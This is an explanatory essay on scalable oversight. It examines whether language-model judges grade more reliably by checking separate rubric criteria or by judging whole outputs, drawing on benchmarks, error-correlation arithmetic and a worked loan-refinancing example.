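# Whether checking local rubric criteria is easier than judging whole outputs

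## What does the argument for checking local criteria claim?

Language models now write legal advice, research code, financial memos and other long outputs that have no answer key, so someone has to read them and decide whether they are good. Human experts are slow at this. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, estimates that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one paper. Developers therefore give much of the work to a second language model, which reads the task and the output and returns a score or a decision. Here, "judge" means either the person or the model doing this work.

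Judging gets harder when the writer of the output is better at the task than the judge. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The problem affects training because developers reward a model for outputs that the judge rates highly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says a central difficulty is getting a reliable reward when the supervisors are less capable than the system they supervise. One response is to split the question into easier subquestions. Iterated amplification, a training scheme from 2018, combines the answers to such subquestions into a training signal for the hard question. Rubrics apply a similar idea to judging, with the subquestions written in advance.

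### Rubrics and criteria

A rubric is a written list of criteria for assessing an output, often with points or weights. In their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require that the criteria be explicit, clearly structured and divided into mutually independent units, and that different evaluators can verify each one and get the same result. A criterion states a single thing that the output should or should not do. Checking it means deciding whether the output meets it, and the verdict is usually yes or no.

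The criteria in published benchmarks are quite concrete. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals in finance and law wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 questions, weighted from −10 to +10. One finance question is about the early warnings to set before a liquidity ratio falls too low. A criterion worth +10 requires the response to define that ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by 30-day stressed net cash outflows. Another, worth +7, reads: "The response explicitly states that you should use prearranged secured borrowing". A judge who has never worked in a bank can check both, because the formula and the advice are written into the criteria.

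A combination rule then turns the verdicts into one score or decision. PRBench adds up the weights of the criteria that the judge marks "yes" and divides the total by the sum of all positive weights. Criteria for harmful content have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the score. PaperBench arranges its criteria as a tree. The judge decides only the lowest items, and each item above them receives the weighted average of the items below it.

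### One question or many

A judge can apply the same rubric in different ways. In holistic judging, the judge gives one verdict or score on the whole output, with or without written guidance. In whole-rubric judging, the judge receives all the criteria at once and gives a verdict on each. In per-criterion judging, the judge evaluates each criterion in a separate call.

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) use whole-rubric judging in *Prosa*, a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. A single call contains the conversation, the response and the full list of criteria, and the judge answers yes or no for each criterion. This saves money because the judge reads the conversation only once. They contrast this method with WildBench, an earlier benchmark whose judge also reads a checklist but returns only a number from 1 to 10, which is holistic judging with guidance. *Autorubric*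 (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, makes a separate call for each criterion, or for each pairing of judge and criterion when there are several judges. The PaperBench judge combines the two approaches, deciding one criterion at a time with the entire rubric in view.

The vocabulary is not settled. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) uses the education scholar Brookhart's definition, under which judging is holistic when the rater applies all criteria at the same time. That definition can also include whole-rubric judging. When comparing papers, it is safer to check whether the rater gives one verdict for the output or one for each criterion.

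### The case that proponents make

Malaquias Junior and colleagues argue that only a strong judge can reliably combine many dimensions of quality into a single holistic score. When the judge assesses each criterion separately, they write, each verdict is "local to one criterion and therefore simpler to elicit". They conclude that weaker and cheaper judges suffice.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, goes further, claiming that "with the rubric in hand, grading reduces to applying it". On this view, writing the rubric is the step that requires intelligence. Lin's system for exam questions uses an expensive model once, to extract each question and its scoring standard from the source documents. Small models then do all the grading. The rubrics include the official reference answer where one exists, so the small models often have the correct solution when they grade.

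Rao and Callison-Burch are more cautious and give different kinds of reasons. They argue that separate criteria lower the risk that a judge confuses distinct qualities or that its overall impression influences every verdict (the halo effect). Developers can also find unreliable criteria by measuring how far judges agree on each one, and a system in training can learn which criteria it fails. None of these benefits implies that a weak judge can replace a strong one. They write that rubrics "structure evaluation but do not eliminate these failures".

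What the argument does, in its strong form, is take the work of integration away from the judge and give it to a rubric writer and a formula. For that to yield sound oversight by a weaker judge, four claims have to be true, and any of them can be false while the rest are true:

1. Each check is easier than the judgment of the whole output.
2. The criteria together cover what matters.
3. The combination rule is right, so that correct verdicts produce a correct result.
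4. The judge's errors on different checks are not strongly correlated.

### A memo that passes its checks

Suppose a firm asks a model whether to refinance a loan, and the model writes a memo recommending it. The memo correctly gives the monthly saving as 150, the exit fee on the old loan as 4,500, and the remaining term as 24 months. The rubric has one criterion for the accuracy of each figure and a fourth for a clear recommendation. A judge with the loan papers can check all four in a minute, and the memo passes each one.

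But 24 months at 150 come to 3,600 and the fee is 4,500, so the firm would lose 900 by following a memo that received full marks. It would need 30 months to break even.

The rubric had a gap, and the judge made no mistake in applying it. Each of the four criteria concerns a local property, one that a judge can decide from one part of the output, given the criterion and any reference. The memo's fault is in a global property, which depends on how the parts relate to one another or on something the output leaves out. Starace and colleagues assume there is no such gap when they write that satisfying all the items below a point in their tree means the point is fulfilled. That inference fails for a tree with "the memo gives sound advice" at the top and the four loan criteria below it.

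Measurement specialists call this kind of coverage content validity. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a standard way to estimate it, in which a panel of experts judges whether each item is essential. A panel might well call all four loan criteria essential. The procedure is good at finding items that don't belong, but it doesn't detect missing ones because the panel votes only on the items it is given. PRBench's writers were instructed to cover all aspects of a perfect response, and a second expert who reviewed and edited each task could have noticed omissions. But the later validation study had a similar weakness, because outside experts only marked each existing criterion "agree" or "disagree".

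A fifth criterion, "the recommendation follows from the figures", would close the gap but bring back the difficulty, because the judge would have to multiply the saving by the months and subtract the fee, which is the calculation the firm wanted from the memo. Most judges could do this simple calculation, but oversight researchers worry about cases where the judge can't do the corresponding step, or can't do it as well as the model.

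The fifth criterion also fits poorly with the usual rules for writing rubrics. Akyürek and colleagues want each criterion to contain all the information needed for a verdict. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, requires that a judge be able to assess each criterion from the response alone, without reference to the other criteria. Rules like these keep checks simple and steer rubric writers towards local properties. A judge cannot decide whether the advice follows without the figures that three of the other criteria are about, and nothing in the criterion's wording indicates the answer.

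A rubric writer could supply that hint and write "the memo says that refinancing would lose the firm 900" instead. A weak judge can check this by reading, but the writer has now done the calculation. Lin divides the labour this way, which makes sense for an examination, where a board has often published the official answer and there may be thousands of scripts to mark. The benefit is much less clear when the model's answer is the best one anybody has. A stronger model could write the criterion, but then the weak judge would be taking that model's arithmetic on trust.

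These papers use "easier" loosely. Starace and colleagues split each item until they estimate that an expert who knows the paper could review it in under 15 minutes, and they add that such small requirements make grading easier for the judge. The 15-minute limit concerns an expert's time, but oversight by a weaker judge needs checks that take less skill, and a quick check for an expert may still be too hard for everyone else. A single criterion can also require evidence from many places. One item in PaperBench requires the recorded scores to show that removing a component of a method lowers the average result in every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup. The judge must go through a whole set of results to reach one yes-or-no verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) makes the general point that a check often depends on several pieces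 of evidence scattered across the output or the record of an agent's actions.

Suppose now that the judge does the calculation and fails the memo on the fifth criterion. With equal weights, the memo still scores 80%, even though following it would cost the firm 900. A memo that rightly advises against refinancing, but is worded too cautiously to pass the check for a clear recommendation, gets the same score. Unequal weights help only partly. PRBench reserves its weights of +8 to +10 for criteria a response must meet to address the question adequately, but a response that misses one loses only that criterion's share of the total. Requiring every criterion to pass would reject both memos. Even if all five verdicts are correct, then, they do not determine what the firm should do.

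The remaining claim is that using many criteria limits the effect of a judge's mistakes. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, which describes a system for testing software that contains language models, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) break an evaluation into many yes-or-no questions. They expect the number of questions to act as an "error buffer": a judge that misreads one question is unlikely to misread every related one, so the share of "yes" answers stays stable. This is plausible for mistakes in reading a question, but a judge that misjudges the output can get several related questions wrong at once. Suppose the refinancing memo falsely adds that the savings will soon repay the fee, and the rubric has three criteria on the point: the recommendation follows, the memo is right about whether the fee pays for itself, and the memo is right about when. A judge that believes the added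 sentence gets all three wrong on every repeat, so the share of "yes" answers is stable but too high.

Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as independent, meaning that the criteria divide the subject matter into separate units. Whether a judge's errors on those criteria are independent depends on the judge. Judging each criterion in a separate call removes one way for an error to spread from one verdict to the next, but the same model still answers every call, with the same gaps in its understanding.

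### Right about the criteria, right about the output

Some studies of this argument measure accuracy on single criteria, while others measure accuracy on the final verdict. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge an instruction, a response and one criterion, and compares its yes or no with a reference label. It tests single verdicts because errors in them may pass through the combined score into benchmark results and training. In *RubricBench* (2026), the judge ends by choosing the better of two responses (comparative judgment), and accuracy is how often it chooses correctly.

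A judge's accuracy on individual criteria can differ from the accuracy of its overall decision. If a judge passes the refinancing memo on its original four criteria, every verdict is correct, but the judge approves a refinancing that loses money. If it instead misreads the exit fee and wrongly fails that check, one of its four verdicts is wrong, but under a rule that all must pass, it correctly rejects the memo.

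Agreement between judges is another measure, but it doesn't by itself show that their judgments are correct, although papers sometimes present it that way. Malaquias Junior and colleagues test whether three judges rank the same 16 models in the same order, and they leave a comparison with human graders to later work. Lin's main statistic is the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from the choice of judge. As a safeguard, Lin also has the judges grade empty answer sheets and the published official answers, to confirm that the empty sheets score nothing and the official answers get nearly full marks. Without a check of this kind, any number of judges could agree on all four loan criteria and recommend the same bad deal.

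High accuracy on single criteria supports only the claim that checks are easy, and only if the same judge is less accurate on the whole output. Accuracy on the final verdict depends on all four claims, so low accuracy there does not show whether the errors came from the judge, the list of criteria or the combination rule.

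## How do verdicts on single criteria combine into a verdict on the whole?

Suppose a judge applies a rubric of 20 criteria and gets each verdict right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. If an output must meet every criterion to pass, a faultless output passes only when the judge makes no mistakes. The chance of that is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the rule rejects nearly two in three faultless outputs. To pass 95% of them, the judge would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each criterion.

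The same rule is very good at stopping bad outputs. An output with one flaw passes only if the judge misses the flaw and makes no mistake on the other 19 criteria, which happens about 2% of the time. The rule may suit a developer who would rather throw away good work than release bad work, but it suits measurement less well.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses this rule to rank models on questions about workplace spreadsheets. Its rubrics have 3 to 30 criteria, about 11 on average, and the best model meets every criterion in 38.3% of attempts. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion a response met, it would pass a perfect answer 57% of the time on an 11-criterion task and only 21% of the time on a 30-criterion task. The paper's judge can open the spreadsheet and run code, so it should make fewer mistakes than that, but its mistakes could still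 partly explain low scores on the longest rubrics.

### Adding up points

A single mistaken verdict affects a weighted sum much less. With 20 equally weighted criteria, it moves the score by 5 percentage points. But a fatal flaw also lowers the score by only 5 points. If the judge is right on 95% of verdicts, its mistakes alone give a faultless output's score a standard deviation of about 5 points. When this judge scores a faultless output and one with a single fatal flaw, the flawed output scores at least as high about 37% of the time.

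One financial research task in *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is to calculate the share of US social media advertising revenue that went to Meta. The rubric gives 70 of its 100 points for finding the right sources and figures, 10 for adding up Meta's revenue, 10 for the division and 10 for the final answer. A response that makes a mistake only in the division also gets the final answer wrong, but still scores 80. Wang and colleagues report both the average score and the strict pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. Claude Opus 5 has the highest average score, at 87.59%, while GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest strict pass rate, at 71.54%.

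Giving important criteria more weight helps if the rubric writer knows which ones they are. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* compared experts' weights with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the experts tended to give more weight to the criteria that the panel rated less necessary.

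Several benchmarks therefore combine the two rules. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents, adds up weighted criteria but caps the score, for example at 60%, if the code fails a criterion the task's author marked as essential. It also has unweighted preconditions, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. *DeliverBench* (2026) likewise gives its fatal criteria a weight of zero and checks them separately from the sum. If only three of the 20 criteria are mandatory, the judge from the opening example wrongly rejects 14% of faultless outputs, compared with 64% when all 20 are. The person writing the rubric still has to foresee which flaws will be fatal.

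When a rule combines an overall cutoff with a minimum for each component, the minimum can have little effect on the verdict. *EverydayBench* (2026) passes a piece of digital work if it scores at least 85% overall and no component falls below 3 on a five-point scale. Removing the component minimum raises the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, a difference of five runs. Changing the overall cutoff has a much larger effect, with 53.86% of runs passing at 75% and 7.38% at 95%.

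### How much averaging helps

The usual argument for many criteria is that the judge's mistakes will average out. How far they do depends on whether the mistakes occur together. Let each verdict have an error with variance s², and let any two errors have correlation r. The sum of n errors then has n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

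error variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With n independent checks, the variance would be s²/n. The number of independent checks that would give the same variance as the correlated ones is therefore:

effective number of checks = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 checks with a correlation of r = 0.3, the effective number of checks is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

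| Correlation between errors | 5 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Researchers have applied the formula to panels of language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten judges choosing between responses, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In *RoPoLL* (2026), correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges imply that a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent judges.

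These figures can't be applied directly to a rubric, because a panel puts one question to many models and a rubric puts many questions to one model. Asking different questions should make the errors less alike, but using the same model should make them more alike. Correlations between criterion scores average about 0.60 in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), but they don't show how alike the errors are, because scores also rise together when one output is better than another. The 0.3 used here is an illustration.

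The formula so far covers only mistakes in applying the criteria. A rubric can also miss part of what makes an output good, as the loan rubric did when it had no criterion on whether the advice followed from the figures. Let t² be the variance in quality that no criterion captures, and assume that this missing part is independent of the judge's errors. The rubric's total error variance is then:

t² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

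If s² is 1 and there are 20 checks with a correlation of 0.3, the second term is 0.335. If a holistic judge of the same outputs has an error variance of 1, the same as a single check, the rubric is more accurate as long as t² is below 0.665. With an unlimited number of equally correlated criteria, that limit would rise only to 0.7. A rubric writer in this position would do better to look for the part of quality that the criteria miss than to split the existing criteria more finely.

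The comparison also depends on how good the holistic judge is. If the judge's error variance is 0.335 or less, the rubric can't do better, even with perfect coverage. If single checks are easier than judging the whole, s² will be smaller than the holistic variance, and the rubric can have a bigger gap in coverage and still do better.

This model assumes that a judge's errors average zero, but a judge that is too lenient on every criterion will give a score that is too high however many criteria there are. It also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the part of quality the rubric misses, but a fault outside the rubric may also mislead the judge about related criteria. Finally, it treats quality as a single amount, so strengths elsewhere can make up for a flaw that should be fatal.

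Equal weights are another simplification. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the chance that a weighted rubric prefers the worse of two responses, assuming that each criterion favours the better response on average. If all criteria are equally informative and equally correlated, the bound falls exponentially with the effective number of criteria. They then choose weights that keep correlated criteria from being counted several times over, and estimate the correlations from responses without human labels.

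With GPT-4o as the judge, these weights gave 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for weights that a model assigned. The lead over the model's weights is only about three of the 350 pairs tested. The three methods ranked in the same order on a second benchmark of 10,200 human preferences, scoring 73.7%, 71.2% and 72.6% respectively. Correcting for correlation seems to help, but only by a few points.

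*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a method from educational testing. The method estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, then finds the overall quality that best explains the verdicts. Two responses with equal points can therefore get different scores. Training a small model on these scores instead of point totals raised the share of criteria it met by 1.7 percentage points, with one training run per condition. Two of the method's assumptions are awkward for oversight. It assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, so it does not account for the shared errors described above. It also assumes that all criteria reflect a single underlying quality, so a criterion whose failure is fatal could count for very little if it is unrelated to the rest.

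### When one criterion depends on another

Chen and colleagues define a rubric as having mutually independent criteria, but many real rubrics don't. Some of the spreadsheet criteria in *GDP.xlsx* apply only if the response mentions a particular item, and others forbid a particular error. An empty response satisfies nearly all of these because it mentions nothing and makes no errors. By Garre and colleagues' counts, it would meet 263 of their 791 criteria, so a flat average over all criteria would give it 33%. Their strict rule avoids this because every rubric also has at least one criterion that requires content.

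*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a score for each response steers a model's training. It distinguishes two kinds of dependency. With a prerequisite, one criterion deserves full credit only if another holds. For example, a response deserves little credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false. With an activation condition, a criterion applies only in some circumstances. A penalty for leaving out a medical caveat, for instance, makes sense only if the response gives medical advice. A flat sum counts the points or penalties even when the prerequisite or condition isn't met. This error can occur even when the judge decides each criterion correctly, so a better judge would not fix it.

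Their method, GEAR, has a language model read the task and the rubric before it sees any response, and mark which criteria depend on which. When a criterion's condition fails, GEAR keeps 0.6 of the criterion's credit if the condition is a weak prerequisite, 0.2 if it is a strong one, and none if it is an activation condition. The judge gives probabilities, so the reduction grows with the probability that the condition fails. Suppose the judge assigns a 90% probability that the loan memo compares the saving with the exit fee, but only a 10% probability that it states the fee correctly. If stating the fee correctly is a strong prerequisite for the comparison, GEAR multiplies 0.9 by (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) and gets about 0.25, whereas a flat sum would use 0.9.

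Lv and colleagues trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on medical, writing and legal tasks. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.4 with a flat sum and 72.6 with GEAR, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.6 and 73.9. Removing all credit whenever a condition failed did worse than the flat sum, at 64.0 and 64.1. This rule resembles the one in *Interlock* (2026), which multiplies a criterion's yes-or-no credit by the credit of every criterion it depends on. A single mistaken "no" on a prerequisite then removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it, which is a smaller version of the problem with requiring all criteria to pass.

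The gain seems to come from the dependencies themselves. When the researchers rewired them at random, the 7-billion-parameter model's medical score fell slightly below the flat sum's. Writing the conditions into the criteria and then using a flat sum produced a little over half of GEAR's average improvement, so careful wording solves much of the problem without any new mathematics.

GEAR also removes some deserved credit along with the false credit, and how much is harder to establish. On an automatic test that relied on the judge's own scores, it kept only 27% of the credit for criteria whose conditions held. On 300 cases labelled by people, it kept 65%, while the hard rule kept 23%. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but they were judging fit with the rubric, not expert correctness. Two annotators found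 91.7% of a sample of links valid, but they did not look for links that the model had missed. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that GEAR cannot recover a criterion that the rubric omits, so it would not have closed the gap in the loan rubric.

### Learning the rule from human ratings

A developer can fit the combination rule to people's overall ratings, much as psychologists have fitted formulas to experts' judgments, instead of choosing weights and dependencies by hand. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) did this with a version of GPT-3.5, a much weaker judge than today's models. The judge answered nine questions about each conversation between a user and an IT-support assistant. Eight were about qualities such as conciseness and the choice of citations, and the ninth was about how satisfied the user would be overall, on a scale from 1 to 4.

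A small neural network then took the probabilities that the judge gave to each possible answer and learned to predict individual human annotators' satisfaction ratings. It was trained on 741 ratings of artificial conversations and tested on 223 real ones. The judge's direct answer to the satisfaction question had a typical error of 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average rating in the training data. Adjusting that single answer to each annotator's habits reduced the error to 0.78. Using all nine answers reduced it to 0.42, and the correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.21 to 0.35. The size of the improvement is uncertain because a correlation of 0.35 would normally go with a much smaller reduction in error.

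Hashemi and colleagues also gave the network the annotators' own answers to the eight specific questions, alongside the judge's. The correlation rose to 0.72, and without the judge's answers it was 0.63. So the learned rule could predict satisfaction fairly well from good verdicts, and much of the error came from GPT-3.5's verdicts. The rule also differed from person to person. Without settings for individual annotators, the correlation on the real conversations fell from 0.35 to 0.20.

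Dropping the overall question also made the predictions worse, which suggests that the judge's overall answer contained some information missing from its eight specific answers. The network could learn to use that information because people had given the conversations overall ratings, which they could do because they were rating their own satisfaction. When no available person can assess an output as a whole, as with some proofs and legal strategies, there are no trustworthy overall ratings to fit, and someone has to choose the combination rule without them.

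## Do language-model judges decide better with separate criteria?

A good combination rule helps little if the individual checks are no easier than judging the whole output. Researchers can test whether they are easier by giving the same judge the same outputs twice, asking it once for an overall verdict and once to work through the parts. They then compare both sets of verdicts with expert scores or known labels.

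Prompts with separate criteria usually differ from holistic prompts in more than how they split the judgment. A prompt with ten criteria tells the judge far more about what makes a good answer than a prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 10. If the judge does better with the ten criteria, the extra information may be the reason, and a holistic prompt with the same information might do just as well.

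Extra detail can also make a judge worse. For *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite grading rubrics to include an expert persona, explicit decision rules and worked examples. In one test, judges scored how far a response complied with a harmful request. Their average error was 10–15% of the scale with the original rubric and 44–52% with the rewritten one. When a long, decomposed prompt does well or badly, it is therefore hard to tell whether the separate criteria or the extra detail is responsible.

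### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, kept the level of detail similar across prompts. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. The judge works in one of four ways:

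- **Candidate split:** it lists the claims in the candidate and checks each against the reference.
- **Holistic:** it considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, with an instruction not to break the answer into claims.
- **Reference split:** it lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Two-way split:** it does both.

Each method uses a single call, so the experiment doesn't test per-criterion judging.

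Each of the three sets has 200 questions, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate is an exact copy of the reference and counts as supported. In TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the other candidate is false. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. In both, the other candidate contains only the first half of the correct answers and counts as partially supported.

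| Question set and judge | Candidate split | Holistic | Reference split | Two-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| ASQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not run | not run |
| TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
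| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | not run | not run |

On ASQA, the candidate split is 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than holistic judging, while the reference split is 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. With the candidate split, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite score only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by calling every ASQA candidate supported. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half-answers as partial with the candidate split, 46.5% with the holistic prompt and 87% with the reference split. On QAMPARI, the candidate split is again the least accurate, but by smaller margins, and the other methods are nearly perfect.

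On TruthfulQA, the candidate split is at least as accurate as holistic judging for every judge. The difference is statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, where it is about 3 points each.

One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives only the 1923 date. A judge that lists the candidate's claims finds one true claim, while a judge that lists the reference's claims finds two, one of which is missing from the candidate. Opus 4.6 called the candidate supported when it split the candidate into claims, but partially supported when it split the reference or used the holistic prompt.

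Splitting the candidate into claims checks precision, the share of the candidate's claims that the reference supports. Splitting the reference into claims checks recall, the share of the reference's claims that the candidate covers. If the candidate makes n claims, the reference contains m, and k of them match, precision is k/n and recall is k/m.

| Candidate answer about the bridge | Precision | Recall |
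|---|---|---|
| Both dates | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| The 1923 date only | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| One wrong date | 0/1 | 0/2 |
| Both dates and an invented detail | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Either split can catch a plain misconception, which scores zero on both measures, but only the reference split can catch an omission. In the last row, the candidate covers the whole reference and adds something false. A judge using the reference split has no reason to look for the addition. Zhang's three main sets contain no candidates of this kind, so the experiment doesn't test the reference split where it should be weakest.

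The two-way split covers both kinds of fault, but on ASQA it was 7.5 to 13 points less accurate than the reference split alone. This may be because the judge still has to merge two lists of findings into one label, and splitting the answer doesn't make that step easier. The two-way split also used 71–74% more tokens than the holistic prompt, compared with 28–29% more for the reference split.

The candidate-split prompt is at a disadvantage because it never mentions completeness and the holistic prompt does. Zhang therefore tried other wordings, including a candidate-split prompt that asks about completeness, on 50 ASQA candidates. Opus 4.6 judged 78% of them correctly with every version of the candidate split and 88–94% with the holistic versions.

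Another control kept the holistic instructions but used the candidate split's output form, which has fields for supported and unsupported claims. Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, most of the way to the candidate split's 78% and 58%. These drops amount to only four or five verdicts each, but they suggest that a form built around the candidate's claims may be enough to make a judge overlook omissions, even without an instruction to split the answer.

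All the forms ask for the verdict before the lists of claims. A judge that fills in the fields in order, without reasoning beforehand, chooses its verdict before writing any claims. A form that asked for the claims first might therefore show a larger benefit from splitting.

### What counts as a complete answer

The ASQA labels also favour the reference split. A half-answer counts as partial because it leaves out part of the reference, and the reference split checks for such omissions. The split's high accuracy shows that judges can follow a strict standard of completeness, but a person might not use that standard.

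Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them ASQA half-answers. In one of these, the question is when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The candidate gives the correct date but omits the amendment's passage earlier that year, which the reference includes. The constructed label is "partially supported", but Zhang considered the answer "supported".

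Those nine changes reverse the order of the methods. Under the constructed labels, the three judges got 55 to 59 of the 60 right with the reference split, 50 to 55 with the holistic prompt and 48 to 53 with the candidate split. Under the hand labels, they got 54 or 55 right with the candidate split, 52 or 53 with the holistic prompt and 50 to 52 with the reference split. The sample is small, one person labelled it, and the candidate split leads the holistic prompt by only one or two answers. But the judges' verdicts were the same in both counts. The ranking changed because the two sets of labels disagree on whether a harmless omission makes an answer "partial".

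Full answers written by language models raise the same problem. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 answered 50 ASQA questions, judges using the reference split accepted only 19–36% of the answers as supported, depending on the judge. Zhang had labelled all the answers supported without checking that they covered the reference, so some of the rejections were probably correct. Other answers may have been rejected for omitting details that few readers would want.

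A rubric of required content, like those in PRBench, resembles the reference split, except that a person chooses the items in advance. The ASQA results suggest that such a list can make a judge much better at noticing omissions, and that much of the benefit depends on the person who decides which items an answer needs.

### One rubric or a tree of criteria

Dev and colleagues compared five grading methods with expert scores, and two of the methods bear directly on splitting the judgment into criteria. With the single rubric, the judge reads the whole scoring guide and returns one score, so it judges holistically with guidance. With criteria decomposition, a model turns the guide into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and the final score depends on their weights. They used criteria decomposition on 235 persuasive essays by school students (PERSUADE) and 596 responses to harmful requests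 (HarmBench).

The figures below are average errors as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | Essays, single rubric | Essays, decomposed | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
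| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

Decomposition has the higher error in all ten comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.4 points on the essays and 9 to 25 points on the harmful requests. The report's headline result, that the single rubric reduces error by 9 to 25 points, has the same range by coincidence. It measures the single rubric's advantage over weaker baseline graders that also used single-rubric prompts. These baselines were GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading and built on an older generation of models.

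The poor results for decomposition may have more to do with how the checks were combined than with the checks themselves. Dev and colleagues chose the weights by minimising error on synthetic examples. A model wrote each example to match a target score, and the researchers kept it only if a second model gave it the same score, which probably removed many borderline cases. In their published essay tree, structure and coherence carry 49% of the weight and the use of evidence only 15%. The three judges with results for both kinds of essay had errors of 9–11% on the synthetic essays and 14–18% on the real ones. Dev and colleagues suspect that the method overfitted to the synthetic data.

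A weighted sum also seems a poor match for these scoring guides. The essay guide assigns a 3 out of 6 to work with "one or more" of several weaknesses, so a single weakness can keep the score low. The guide for harmful requests has stricter conditions. If someone asks for malicious code, for example, a response with no code doesn't count as compliance, however much it explains. A judge reading the whole guide can apply that rule directly, while a sum may still give the response partial credit for its other qualities.

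On the other two tests, Dev and colleagues used a method closer to an ordinary rubric. The judge answers yes or no for each required item in a separate call, and the score is the number of items met. On 48 answers to specialist biology questions, this method had a lower error than the single rubric for three of the five judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell the most, from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 12.0% to 14.4%. The three that improved were the smaller models, though Dev and colleagues caution that the differences may be due to chance. On 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, judging items separately was worse for all five judges.

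The biology experts scored answers with one point per item, so a judge that checks items separately follows the same procedure. Even so, the larger models did at least as well when they read the whole list and gave a single score.

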